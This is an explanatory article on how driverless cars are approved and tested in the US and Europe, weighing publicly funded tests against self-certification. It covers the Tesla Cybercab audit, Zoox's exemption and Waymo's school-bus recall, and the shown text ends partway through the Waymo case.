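# Public funding for autonomous vehicle testing, and tests fixed before development

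## How cars are approved today, and what the dispute is about

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that drives itself without anyone on board having to watch the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, a driverless taxi that passengers hail by phone. Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 cars in more than two dozen big cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Governments differ over who should judge whether such cars are safe enough for public streets, what proof to ask for and who should pay for it.

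In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that approve cars before sale will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object, according to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent them in July. As of late 2026, the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is preparing its first tests of driving ability. The Unified Agenda, the US government's published list of planned rules, gave October 2026 as the date for an opening notice.

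### The driving system and the conditions it is built for

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice that opened a consultation on possible rules, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The notice divides this task into sensing, perception, planning and control.

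Suppose a cyclist swings out around a parked delivery van in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. The car's cameras record the scene (sensing). Software identifies a stationary van and a moving cyclist (perception), then determines that the car should slow down and stay behind the cyclist (planning), and the brakes slow the car (control). A fault at any stage can cause the car to hit the cyclist. For example, working brakes won't prevent the crash if the perception software has merged the cyclist with the van.

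Every ADS in service is limited to an operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of central Austin with limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. An ice storm or a trip to Dallas would put the car outside that domain. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial driverless services operate at Level 4 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human inside its domain, and on leaving it must either bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling over, or hand control to a person. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, and none is on sale. A claim that a car such as the Cybercab is safe therefore needs to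 specify where and when.

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states license the driver. The ADS blurs this division because, as Buckley and colleagues point out, it is harder to tell vehicle from operator once software does the driving. A teenager in Texas has to show an examiner that she can drive, but the Cybercab has no driver to examine, and federal vehicle standards contain no driving test. Some states cover part of the gap with permits. California, for example, has separate permits for testing with and without a safety driver on board. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the strategy the US transport department published in September 2026 left the federal and state roles unchanged.

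### Self-certification: the Cybercab in Texas

The United States relies on self-certification by manufacturers. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover such things as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Each standard includes a measure of performance and a test procedure precise enough for others to repeat. Before selling a vehicle, the manufacturer runs and pays for the tests it thinks necessary, then attaches a label certifying that the vehicle meets every applicable standard. No official has to see the vehicle before it is sold, but the government checks compliance afterwards.

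Once a car is on the road, NHTSA can demand information from its maker, obtain cars or parts and check them at public expense, and open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). If the agency finds that a car breaches a standard, or has a dangerous defect despite meeting every standard, it can require a recall, and the maker must fix the cars at its own expense. The power to recall cars for defects is important for driverless cars because most of what could go wrong with them falls outside the standards. Since 2021 companies have also had to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the collision.

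The Cybercab went through the early part of this sequence in a single day. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with a small number of cars, having notified NHTSA that it had certified them. The agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but NHTSA wrote many of its standards for cars with a human driver who needed all of them. Tesla certified that the car meets all *applicable* standards, so the certification depends on questions such as whether a rule about mirrors applies to a car in which nobody looks into them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit is meant to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far it depended on decisions that certain standards do not apply.

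Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued in International Business Times Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that no reasonable interpretation of the standards would let the Cybercab comply. Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the public version of its answers contains no information, so outsiders cannot check the company's reasoning. Opening an audit does not take any cars off the road.

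A company whose vehicle cannot meet the standards may instead ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 the agency had granted only one exemption of this kind, to the delivery-robot company Nuro. Later in 2026 it granted the first for commercial robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. An exemption comes closer to prior approval than certification does, because the agency decides before the cars enter service. By certifying the Cybercab, Tesla avoided that wait but took on the risk that NHTSA would later disagree.

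### Type approval: the same car in Germany

Most other countries, including those in Europe, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker can sell it.

To sell the Cybercab in Germany, Tesla would apply to the country's approval authority, the Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, would run the tests or watch Tesla run them, and Tesla would pay for this. If the design met the requirements, the authority would approve the "type", meaning the design and not any single car. Tesla would then certify that each car it built matched the approved type. If the cars later proved dangerous, the authority could order Tesla to repair or recall them, and it could withdraw the approval, which would stop sales of new ones.

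EU Regulation 2018/858 governs this procedure and brings UN vehicle regulations into European law (European Commission, 2025). For driverless cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) adds procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS itself. A European authority therefore has to judge the car's driving before launch, whereas Tesla could certify the Cybercab in Texas without showing any federal official how it drives.

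Members of a 1958 UN treaty recognise one another's approvals, so a maker with an approval from one country can sell in the others without repeating the process. The United States, Canada and China are outside that treaty. They belong to a 1998 treaty that provides for common technical rules but not for mutual recognition, and each country decides how to bring those rules into its own law. The US transport department has said it wants other countries to recognise self-certification, according to Mondaq, but for now Germany and the United States do not accept each other's approvals or self-certification.

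In both systems, the manufacturer pays for testing before sale, and public money is spent mostly on writing the requirements and checking cars afterwards. The systems differ in who certifies that a car meets the requirements, and in whether that happens before or after an outsider has checked it.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *scenario* is a described traffic situation that engineers can stage on a track or run in a simulator. For example, a child-sized dummy steps out from behind a parked van when the Cybercab is 20 metres away and travelling at 25 miles per hour on a dry road. The description needs the distance and speed before it can serve as a test, because a system that reacts quickly and has good brakes can stop within 20 metres, but no car could stop within five, and a test at that distance would show only whether the car slowed down or swerved.

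An *acceptance criterion* is the result that counts as a pass, stated before the test. For the dummy, it might be that the car stops without contact in all 30 runs. Suppose the engineers run the scenario first, see the car stop in 28 of 30 runs, and decide that 28 is good enough. They may be right, but they picked the pass mark to fit the result, and a reader of their report could not tell whether they would also have accepted 25.

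A system can pass *verification* and still fail *validation*. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system built to that specification does what people need in use. Suppose the Cybercab's specification requires it to stop at red lights and go on green, and engineers verify that it does so correctly a thousand times out of a thousand. Then a storm cuts the power to a junction and the lights go dark. The specification doesn't cover dark signals, so the car sits in the middle of the road or, worse, drives straight through. The verification tests were sound, but no number of further tests at red lights would have revealed this gap.

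A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts it with a single pass-or-fail measure of performance. Part of a safety case for the Cybercab might claim that the car is acceptably safe in Austin in light rain. The argument would be that rain endangers the car mainly by blurring its cameras and lengthening its stopping distance, and that the company has dealt with both. The evidence might include braking results from a wet track, records of how well the software detects pedestrians through wet lenses, and a rule that the fleet stops work in heavier rain. An auditor could reject the evidence, or accept all of it and object that the argument overlooks glare from wet asphalt at night.

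### Three questions that people run together

"The government should test self-driving cars" can mean any of three things, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

Manufacturers pay for most tests today, as the German and Texan examples show. But paying for a test does not necessarily bring the power to stop a sale. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, for example, uses public money to crash-test new models and publish star ratings, but the cars are already legal to sell and a poor rating does not take them off the market.

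A regulator, the company that built the car, or an independent body might write the tests, and might do so before development starts, during development, or after seeing how the car behaves. Who pays for the tests is a separate question. For example, a government could pay for tests that a company wrote last week to suit its own software, and a company could pay to run tests that a regulator published five years earlier.

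If the Cybercab audit ends entirely in Tesla's favour, it will establish that the company certified the car properly against equipment standards, but not how well the software drives. No federal standard tests the driving of an ADS as a whole, although NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which makers do not have to meet yet, includes a test with a child running out from behind parked vehicles. The Congressional Research Service reports that the universities and institutes working with developers have not reached consensus on how to assess the safety of these systems. Even a driving test would show only what the car did in the scenarios tested. How well those results predict its driving in the rest of the operating domain depends on how the testers chose the scenarios, how many runs they made, and whether the developer had already tuned the car to them.

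There are four main positions, and some can be combined because each starts from a different one of these concerns. Supporters of *publicly funded tests* want governments to pay for the testing, or for the tracks, simulators and scenarios it needs, so that proof of safety does not depend on the manufacturer's budget. Supporters of *self-certification backed by recalls* would let manufacturers declare their own cars safe, with investigations, recalls and lawsuits as the check on false declarations. Others want an *audited safety case*, in which the company argues that its system is safe and independent assessors look for flaws in the argument. The last group wants *test plans fixed in advance*, with the tests, pass marks and numbers of runs written down before development or before anyone has seen a result, much as some programmers write each test before the code that has to pass it.

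## The case for paying for tests with public money

Supporters of publicly funded tests argue that companies that pay for their own tests will spend less on proving their cars safe than the proof is worth to everyone else. The strength of this argument depends on what the public money would buy.

Public money might pay for test methods, meaning written scenarios, pass marks and numbers of runs, along with the research needed to show whether cars that score well crash less. For example, someone has to work out that a child-sized dummy should step out 20 metres ahead of the Cybercab rather than 10 or 40. Once they publish the answer, every developer in the world can use it.

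Public money might buy test *sites*, such as tracks with junctions and traffic lights. One is Mcity, a mock town that the University of Michigan opened in 2015. In 2022 the US National Science Foundation gave $5.1 million for the digital systems that now let outside researchers run tests there from their own universities, according to the University of Michigan's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies* (2024). Unlike a test method, a track can hold only so many cars at once, and its owner can charge for each day of use.

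Public money might instead pay for testing each *product*. Testers would run the Cybercab at the dummy 30 times, move on to the next scenario, and repeat much of this when Tesla changes the software. The cost grows with every model and every update, and most of the benefit goes to the company that makes the car.

### Why companies might test too little

Economists call a test method non-rival because one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a thorough library of pedestrian scenarios costs $60 million to write and check, and would save each of ten developers $20 million. The library would save the industry $200 million, but no developer would write it alone, because it would spend $60 million to save $20 million. Each might instead write a less thorough library for $15 million and keep it private. The industry would then spend $150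 million on ten overlapping libraries, all worse than the one it could have had for $60 million.

The ten developers could share the cost, but each would do better if the other nine paid. A developer that has found a scenario its rivals' cars fail also has a reason to keep it secret. One weakness in the argument is that a published scenario loses some of its value as a test if developers tune their software to pass it.

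Crashes also hurt people who are not the maker's customers. If a Cybercab hits a cyclist who swings out around a parked van, she bears the injury, and her family and employer bear some of the cost. Suppose another $10 million of tests would prevent $25 million of harm, but only $6 million of that harm would fall on the company through repairs, damages and lost business. The company would skip the tests even though they are worth more than they cost. Lawsuits and recalls shift some of the harm to makers, and defenders of self-certification think they shift enough.

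One company's crash also harms other developers. In 2018 an Uber test car with a backup driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu, the engineering professor who directs Mcity, and his colleague Greg McGuire argue that public fear since the first widely reported deaths that year has stalled the whole industry.

Montgomery (2018), in a study for the advocacy group SAFE, distinguishes the private benefits of driverless cars, which lead people to buy or ride in them, from the public benefits, which are the basis for policy. On that reasoning, the safety of cyclists is a ground for a subsidy, but an hour freed from driving is not, because the passenger pays for it in the fare.

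Buyers are also poor judges of safety. A passenger can tell whether a ride was smooth, but after a hundred uneventful rides she has learned almost nothing about how the car behaves when a child runs into the road, because that rarely happens. A company that spends more on safety therefore has trouble charging more for it, and a rival that spends less loses few customers.

The maker could publish its results, but people have reason to doubt a seller's claims about its own product. Liu and McGuire cite a study of 25.3 million miles by the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Those are strong results, and insurance claims are harder to manipulate than a company's own account of its crashes, but Waymo was a partner in the study. Liu and McGuire also cite a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which only 13% of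 drivers would trust a ride in a self-driving car. The survey shows that the distrust exists, but not that a government test would remove it.

### What faster adoption is worth

The computer scientist Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *Self-driving cars as a target for philanthropy* that faster adoption would be worth more to society than to firms. Self-driving cars would reduce accidents, cut costs and save time, but carmakers had little incentive to speed up production and adoption beyond what the market demanded. Christiano suggested that donors could pay for research, more testing, lobbying and legal work, or advertising. A government that counts benefits to all its citizens faces the same choice as donors.

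Owen Cotton-Barratt, posting as owencb (2014), in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, took two numbers from Christiano's work: $0.5 billion a year of spending on the technology, and $200 billion a year in benefits once it succeeded. He put them into a formula for research problems of unknown difficulty:

expected benefit per extra dollar = (*p* × *B*) ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

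Here *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of having a solution by the time cumulative spending reaches *y*/*z* times its current total. A commenter had proposed 0.8 for *p* and 10 for *y*/*z*. The numerator is then 0.8 × $200 billion, or $160 billion, and the denominator is $0.5 billion × 2.3, or $1.15 billion. Dividing them gives about $140 of benefit for each extra dollar.

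That is an enormous return, but it depends on rough inputs. The commenter gave almost no argument for the 0.8 or the 10. The formula also divides by current spending, which has grown a lot since 2013. At $10 billion a year, the same calculation gives about 7 to 1. And the formula estimates the return on an average extra dollar spent on the whole problem, so it doesn't show what a dollar spent on testing is worth.

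In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. One lesson he drew in *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) was that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He also wrote that better technology would have made deployment significantly faster. If he is right, a national driving test would probably not have put robotaxis in ten cities by 2023, although more testing might have helped engineers find faults sooner.

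Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar, in *Long-term reasons to favour self-driving cars*, describe a benefit unrelated to crashes. They expect much more automation to follow, for example in medical diagnosis, and think driverless cars give a society early practice in assigning liability, resisting sabotage and coping with unknown errors in code. No company can sell that practice, so it fits the public-good argument well, though they do not estimate its value.

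### A month sooner, at what price?

A worked example shows which assumptions matter. Its savings come from a 2013 estimate by the transport researchers Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman, which the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) reported but did not vet.

| | Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yearly US savings once half of cars drive themselves | $100 billion and 10,000 lives | Fagnant and Kockelman, via GiveWell |
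| B | Effect of the test programme | Every stage of adoption comes one month sooner | Invented for the example |
| C | Average wait before the savings arrive | 15 years | Invented for the example |
| D | Discount rate | 3% a year | Invented for the example |
| E | Cost of the programme | $200 million | First-year sum in the 2016 US proposal described below, for scale only |
| F | Companies' own spending on tests | Unchanged | Invented for the example |

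One month of the savings in A comes to $8.3 billion and about 830 lives, and the total gain from B is the same. If adoption rises in ten steps, each worth $10 billion a year, then a step that comes a month early yields an extra $0.83 billion, and all ten yield $8.3 billion. Discounting at 3% for 15 years reduces that to about $5.3 billion, some 27 times the cost.

A $200 million programme would pay for itself if it brought adoption forward by just over a day. A programme costing $3.9 billion, the full ten-year sum proposed in 2016, would need to bring it forward by about three weeks.

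The result depends almost entirely on B. Liu blames the lack of a federal testing framework for delaying adoption, but neither he nor his university gives a figure for the delay. If companies would have reached the same streets on the same date without the programme, it gains nothing. If the government made the tests compulsory and they delayed a good car by a month, the same arithmetic would give a loss of $5.3 billion.

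Assumption A is shaky too, since Fagnant and Kockelman made their forecast before any driverless taxi service existed. Other writers start from much larger numbers. Montgomery's range of $275 billion to $800 billion a year, for a country where most cars drive themselves, would make a month worth $23 billion to $67 billion before discounting. An essay called *Defeating Mundane Holocausts With Robots* quotes the technologist Brad Templeton's figure of 35,000 American deaths for every year of delay, but a year's delay would cause that many deaths only if the new cars replaced all the old ones at once and never killed anyone.

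The example also leaves out the harm that tests prevent by keeping a bad car off the road.

### A driving test for cars

In October 2024, Liu called on the federal government to develop a national driving test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. His main concern was keeping bad cars off the road. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reports the skills Liu had in mind: turning left at a junction without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and noticing and giving way to a small pedestrian. Liu presented the test as a minimum, much like the one for human drivers, and accepted that no test could prevent every crash. He also said that a voluntary test might be enough.

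Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long complained that federal regulation impedes innovation. Liu answered that any company confident enough to deploy cars on a large scale would find a basic test "small cake". That seems right, but if every serious company passes easily, passengers cannot use the results to tell which of two companies is safer. A test hard enough to distinguish them might cause the delay that Liu expects to avoid.

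Liu has a stake in this, because Mcity has developed its own test programme and would benefit if the government adopted it. His 2025 proposal with McGuire partly addresses this concern by letting companies or third parties run Mcity's tests at any suitably equipped site, after which the companies would self-certify. Under that plan, public money could pay for the method while developers paid for their own test runs. Liu and McGuire report that they have put several commercial systems through the on-road part of the programme and found faults that led to software changes. They don't identify the systems or say whether the makers already knew of the faults, so it is hard to tell how much the tests added.

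Srikanth Saripalli (2018) made a similar proposal in *Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted. Saripalli, an engineer at Texas A&M University who develops autonomous shuttles, compared cars with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a drug by whether it helps patients and how severe its side effects are, and does not require the maker to explain how it works. Saripalli thought this approach suited driving software, because engineers can't always tell why a machine-learning system made a choice but can watch what it does. He suggested putting human test drivers and the software through the same scenarios over many trials, much as a drug trial compares a new medicine with an existing treatment or a placebo. Any car that did at least as well as the people could then go on the road, and regulators could repeat the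 test for software updates.

The comparison with drug trials supports having an outside judge more strongly than it supports public money, because drug companies pay for most trials of their own products and, since 1992, have also paid fees that fund part of the FDA's reviews. Also, patients in a drug trial are a sample, if an imperfect one, of the people who will take the drug, whereas testers choose the scenarios for a driving test. A car might beat human drivers in the 50 scenarios the testers chose and do worse in the ones they left out.

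### The 2016 proposal

The Obama administration asked Congress for public money on a much larger scale. In January 2016 the transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, announced a plan to spend nearly $4 billion over ten years (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Secretary Foxx Unveils President Obama's FY17 Budget Proposal of Nearly $4 Billion*, 2016). The money was for pilot programmes on chosen routes around the country to try out "connected vehicle" systems, in which cars exchange signals with one another or with roadside equipment, though most of the publicity was about self-driving cars. A budget statement on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2016) gives the sum as $3.9 billion and calls the projects "large-scale deployment pilots", but neither it nor the department's announcement mentions a test that a car could fail.

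Under a separate promise, NHTSA was to produce guidance within six months on how fully autonomous vehicles should perform and on the testing and analysis needed to assess them. IEEE Spectrum's *Obama's $4-Billion Self-Driving Car Plan Is All About Laws and Testing* (2016) warned that it might be hard to set standards for so many different technologies.

Members of Congress reacted warmly at first, according to Roll Call's *Washington Heating Up on Self-Driving Cars* (2016), but the committees controlling the money would probably have to approve the request. It was part of a proposed transport budget of $94.5 billion, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation (DOT): FY2017 Appropriations* puts at 26% more than the department had received the year before. Half a year later, neither the House nor the Senate spending bill included the $200 million for the first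 year. Both bills also gave NHTSA much less than the administration had asked for, and Vehicle Service Pros' *Congress says no to autonomous vehicle pilot projects* declared the programme dead.

The department awarded up to $40 million, apparently from money it already had, to Columbus, Ohio, which beat 77 other cities in a competition for transport projects. The closest thing to a self-driving car in the city's plan was a driverless golf cart on a university campus.

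The federal government also issued guidance on self-driving cars. Saripalli counted 116 pages, which the Trump administration cut to 26 without addressing testing. When Liu made his call in 2024, NHTSA's guidelines were still voluntary and still contained no driving test. Congress had refused to pay for road pilots, and the far cheaper work on methods went ahead but produced no test.

### Whether companies need the help

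The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell, examined the field in 2014 and decided its money would do more good elsewhere. Its report, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), concluded that companies appeared to have appropriate incentives to do most of the research and development. General Motors, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz, among others, were aiming to release cars with self-driving capabilities by 2020, and Google was lobbying states for laws that would allow testing. Similarly, according to Brookings (2020), two senior Google engineers went to Detroit in 2011 to look for a carmaker to work with, and when they found none interested, Google took the lead itself.

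Open Philanthropy called this a shallow investigation, based on some reports and conversations with two experts, and had "very limited confidence" in the conclusion. It was also judging the incentive to build the cars, which is different from an incentive to prove them safe in a way that outsiders can check. One of the experts, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, said that people were generally uncertain how safe the systems had to be and how anyone could demonstrate it. GiveWell's footnotes to the assessment also quote a list of research gaps that includes testing, certification and licensing.

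Since then, private companies have put thousands of robotaxis on the road, later than the carmakers hoped but much as Open Philanthropy's guess implied. There is still no agreed way to assess their safety. We would expect this if the public-good argument were right, but also if safety were simply hard to assess.

Smith also thought that existing funders might overlook small companies. Nevada's early rules had in effect limited its market to large companies, on the reasoning that they had more at stake and so would be more careful. A free scenario library and a subsidised track would make it cheaper for small companies to enter while holding them to the same standard.

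### Whether governments back the wrong technology

*Government Roadblock*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked the 2016 proposal, arguing that officials are bad at picking technological winners. Its example is the National Automated Highway System of the 1990s, which combined fairly simple cars with specially equipped roads. The federal government spent $650 million, and a line of Buicks drove more or less hands-free along 7.5 miles of California motorway. The piece also quotes Randal O'Toole of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argued that the 2016 plan repeated the mistake. In his view, cars can download new software overnight, but public authorities that struggle to fill potholes would take years to install roadside electronics, which would be obsolete by the time they finished.

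This is a serious objection to the $4 billion plan, but it has less force against public tests. A test that requires a car to stop for a dummy doesn't commit anyone to cameras, laser sensors or roadside transmitters. Reason concedes that the $1 million Grand Challenge, a race for robotic cars run by the US defence research agency DARPA, helped to start automated driving, and it distinguishes prizes from investments in a technology. A prize race is close to a publicly funded test, since the government sets the course and competitors choose how to finish it.

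Tests can still favour one design by accident. A procedure that has a robot turn the steering wheel would exclude the Cybercab, which doesn't have one, however well it drove.

### Fees in place of taxes

Jason Levine, as director of the Center for Auto Safety, proposed in Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* that developers pay for independent checks through licence fees. A developer would apply for a licence to operate in a stated area, within limits on speed and conditions. Its fee would go to a local or federal licensing authority and fund a panel of outside experts, who would examine the scenarios, the extent of the simulation and how well the car met the safety criteria, then decide whether to allow road tests. Later stages would have their own checks, much as a learner driver gets a permit before a full licence.

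Charging carmakers fees looks better than public funding for testing each product. Taxpayers would not subsidise a carmaker, and the experts would not depend on it for their next contract, because the authority would pay them. Public money for the Cybercab's 30 runs at the dummy would mostly replace money that Tesla ought to spend. Fees also suit a track's running costs, because the track can charge by the day, but they might not cover its construction or give universities and small firms access.

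Methods are harder to fund this way, because somebody has to write the tests before anyone can apply. The $60 million scenario library would cost ten developers $6 million each if they split it evenly. But if only two apply in the first year and the authority wants its money back at once, each pays $30 million and the eight that come later pay nothing. Every developer then has a reason to let others go first, which is the free-riding problem again. A government could avoid this by paying for the library at the start and recovering the cost from fees over many years, but it would lose the money if few companies ever applied.

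## The case for self-certification, recalls and liability

Defenders of self-certification agree that a carmaker might skimp on testing if it bore none of the cost of its crashes. But they think recalls, fines and lawsuits already make it bear enough, and that nobody should have to wait while a government works out what a good driving test looks like. *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025) is one of the fullest statements of this view. James Owens is a former acting head of NHTSA and now the chief legal officer of Nuro, the delivery-robot company, so he knows the system well and has a commercial interest in it.

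### After the car is on sale

In the United States, a carmaker can introduce most new technology without seeking approval, as long as no rule covers it. Owens notes that electronic stability control, which helps stop skids, and automatic emergency braking both reached customers this way long before any rule required them. NHTSA can still seek a fine if a car the company has certified turns out to breach a standard, unless the company took reasonable care.

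Mandatory crash reports should give the agency early warning, but only if they arrive on time. In October 2025 NHTSA told Tesla it was auditing the company's crash reporting because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crash, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Owens thinks the published figures can also mislead, because most readers can't easily compare them with figures for human drivers.

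NHTSA can order recalls for defects that no standard mentions, so it can act against software that drives past stopped school buses. The law firm Holland & Knight says that a driverless car's traffic offence may count as evidence of a safety defect under the national strategy that the transport department published in September 2026.

Lawsuits add a threat that doesn't depend on the regulator. The federal vehicle safety law lets an injured person sue even if the car met every standard. The threat ought to be stronger for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car, because the company usually built the driving software, runs the vehicle and holds the recordings, and it can't blame a human at the wheel. But many cases end in private settlements, from which other developers may learn nothing. Tesla settled one in mid-2026 over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software,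 according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Lawsuits also generally come only after someone has been harmed.

### Why supporters want road experience first

A rule written too early can lock in a design. The federal brake standard includes the sentence "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." That was reasonable when every car had a human driver, but it now obstructs cars that can brake without a pedal. Owens notes that since 2022 a delivery robot that carries nobody has not needed a windscreen, but it may still need windscreen wipers, because the text of a different standard is unclear. NHTSA has spent about a decade looking for such problems. Supporters fear that a detailed driving test written in 2018 would have become just as outdated.

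They also argue that regulators can't write good tests until they know what goes wrong on the road. NHTSA published draft test procedures for driver-assistance systems in 2019, and these led to the emergency-braking standard of 2024. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* describes a 2020 panel where Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, outlined a similar loop for developers. Cars with human drivers record real traffic, simulators replay the recordings and exaggerate the difficult moments, and developers then test the software on the road again to see whether it has improved. Chris Gerdes of Stanford University added that engineers who skip the last step won't know how wrong their simulators are.

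The foundation, which publishes the magazine *Reason*, used this argument against safety campaigners who wanted detailed national rules before any road trials. Federal policy directs agencies to adopt standards agreed by industry bodies where they can. In 2020 those bodies were still writing their standards for autonomous vehicles, partly from what they learned from the trials.

This is a good argument for allowing trials with a safety driver on board, but a weaker one for letting a company remove the driver and sell rides without passing a test. Emergency braking and stability control were introduced in cars whose drivers could still brake if the new system missed something, which a passenger in a Cybercab cannot do. The industry also has far more experience than it did in 2020, since Waymo's system alone had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

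Owens himself doesn't want regulators to wait much longer. He points out that a new vehicle takes about three to eight years to design and bring to production, so companies need to know early what the rules will require. Otherwise, he warns, they may move their work to countries with settled rules. He proposes that NHTSA publish representative traffic scenarios faster and run a programme in which developers share records of unusual scenes. He therefore disagrees with the supporters of public tests mostly about timing, and about whether a car should have to pass before it goes on sale.

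### US policy since April 2025

The transport department's April 2025 framework for automated vehicles leans towards this position. Zoldi's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, listed its principles as safety on public roads, fewer unnecessary rules, and commercial deployment, including of vehicles without manual controls. He called the US model "elegant and effective" because companies can deploy a technology unless it proves unsafe. The agency has since cut crash reporting back to what it considers essential and made exemptions easier to get. Reducing reporting is in tension with a policy that relies on finding faults after launch, though a shorter form may speed up reports.

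*America Leads*, the U.S. Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy, covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. According to Holland & Knight, its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and data that work across state lines. The strategy is not binding, but it commits the department to continue investigating defects and rewriting standards that assume a human driver.

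NHTSA is working on eight of these rewrites, including ones for brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping the rules on braking performance. Once the rewrites are complete, companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

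For now, the most important exemption belongs to Zoox, an Amazon company whose carriage-style robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first tried self-certification, declaring in 2022 that the vehicle met existing standards, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. The two disagreed for about two years before Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under extra oversight that can change as its technology does. It also had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully met the standards, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

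### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars began to break this rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had already designed its system not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and after the update the software would sometimes classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on.

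Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). That day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its far side while children were getting off. No crash occurred, but a media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company approved an urgent fix on 30 October and had it on every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

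The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile collected footage from cameras on its buses. In a letter dated 20 November, it listed 19 violations, including five that month after Waymo had updated its software, though some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. A lawyer for the district wrote, "We cannot allow Waymo to continue endangering our students," according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop running at the start and end of the school day, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, but said on 5 December that it would issue a recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

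The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but didn't change any of them, because they all already had the new software. It was useful because it put the defect and the promised remedy on the public record, so NHTSA could later check whether the remedy fixed the defect.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator. The November software fix could hardly have prevented this, because a person made the mistake.

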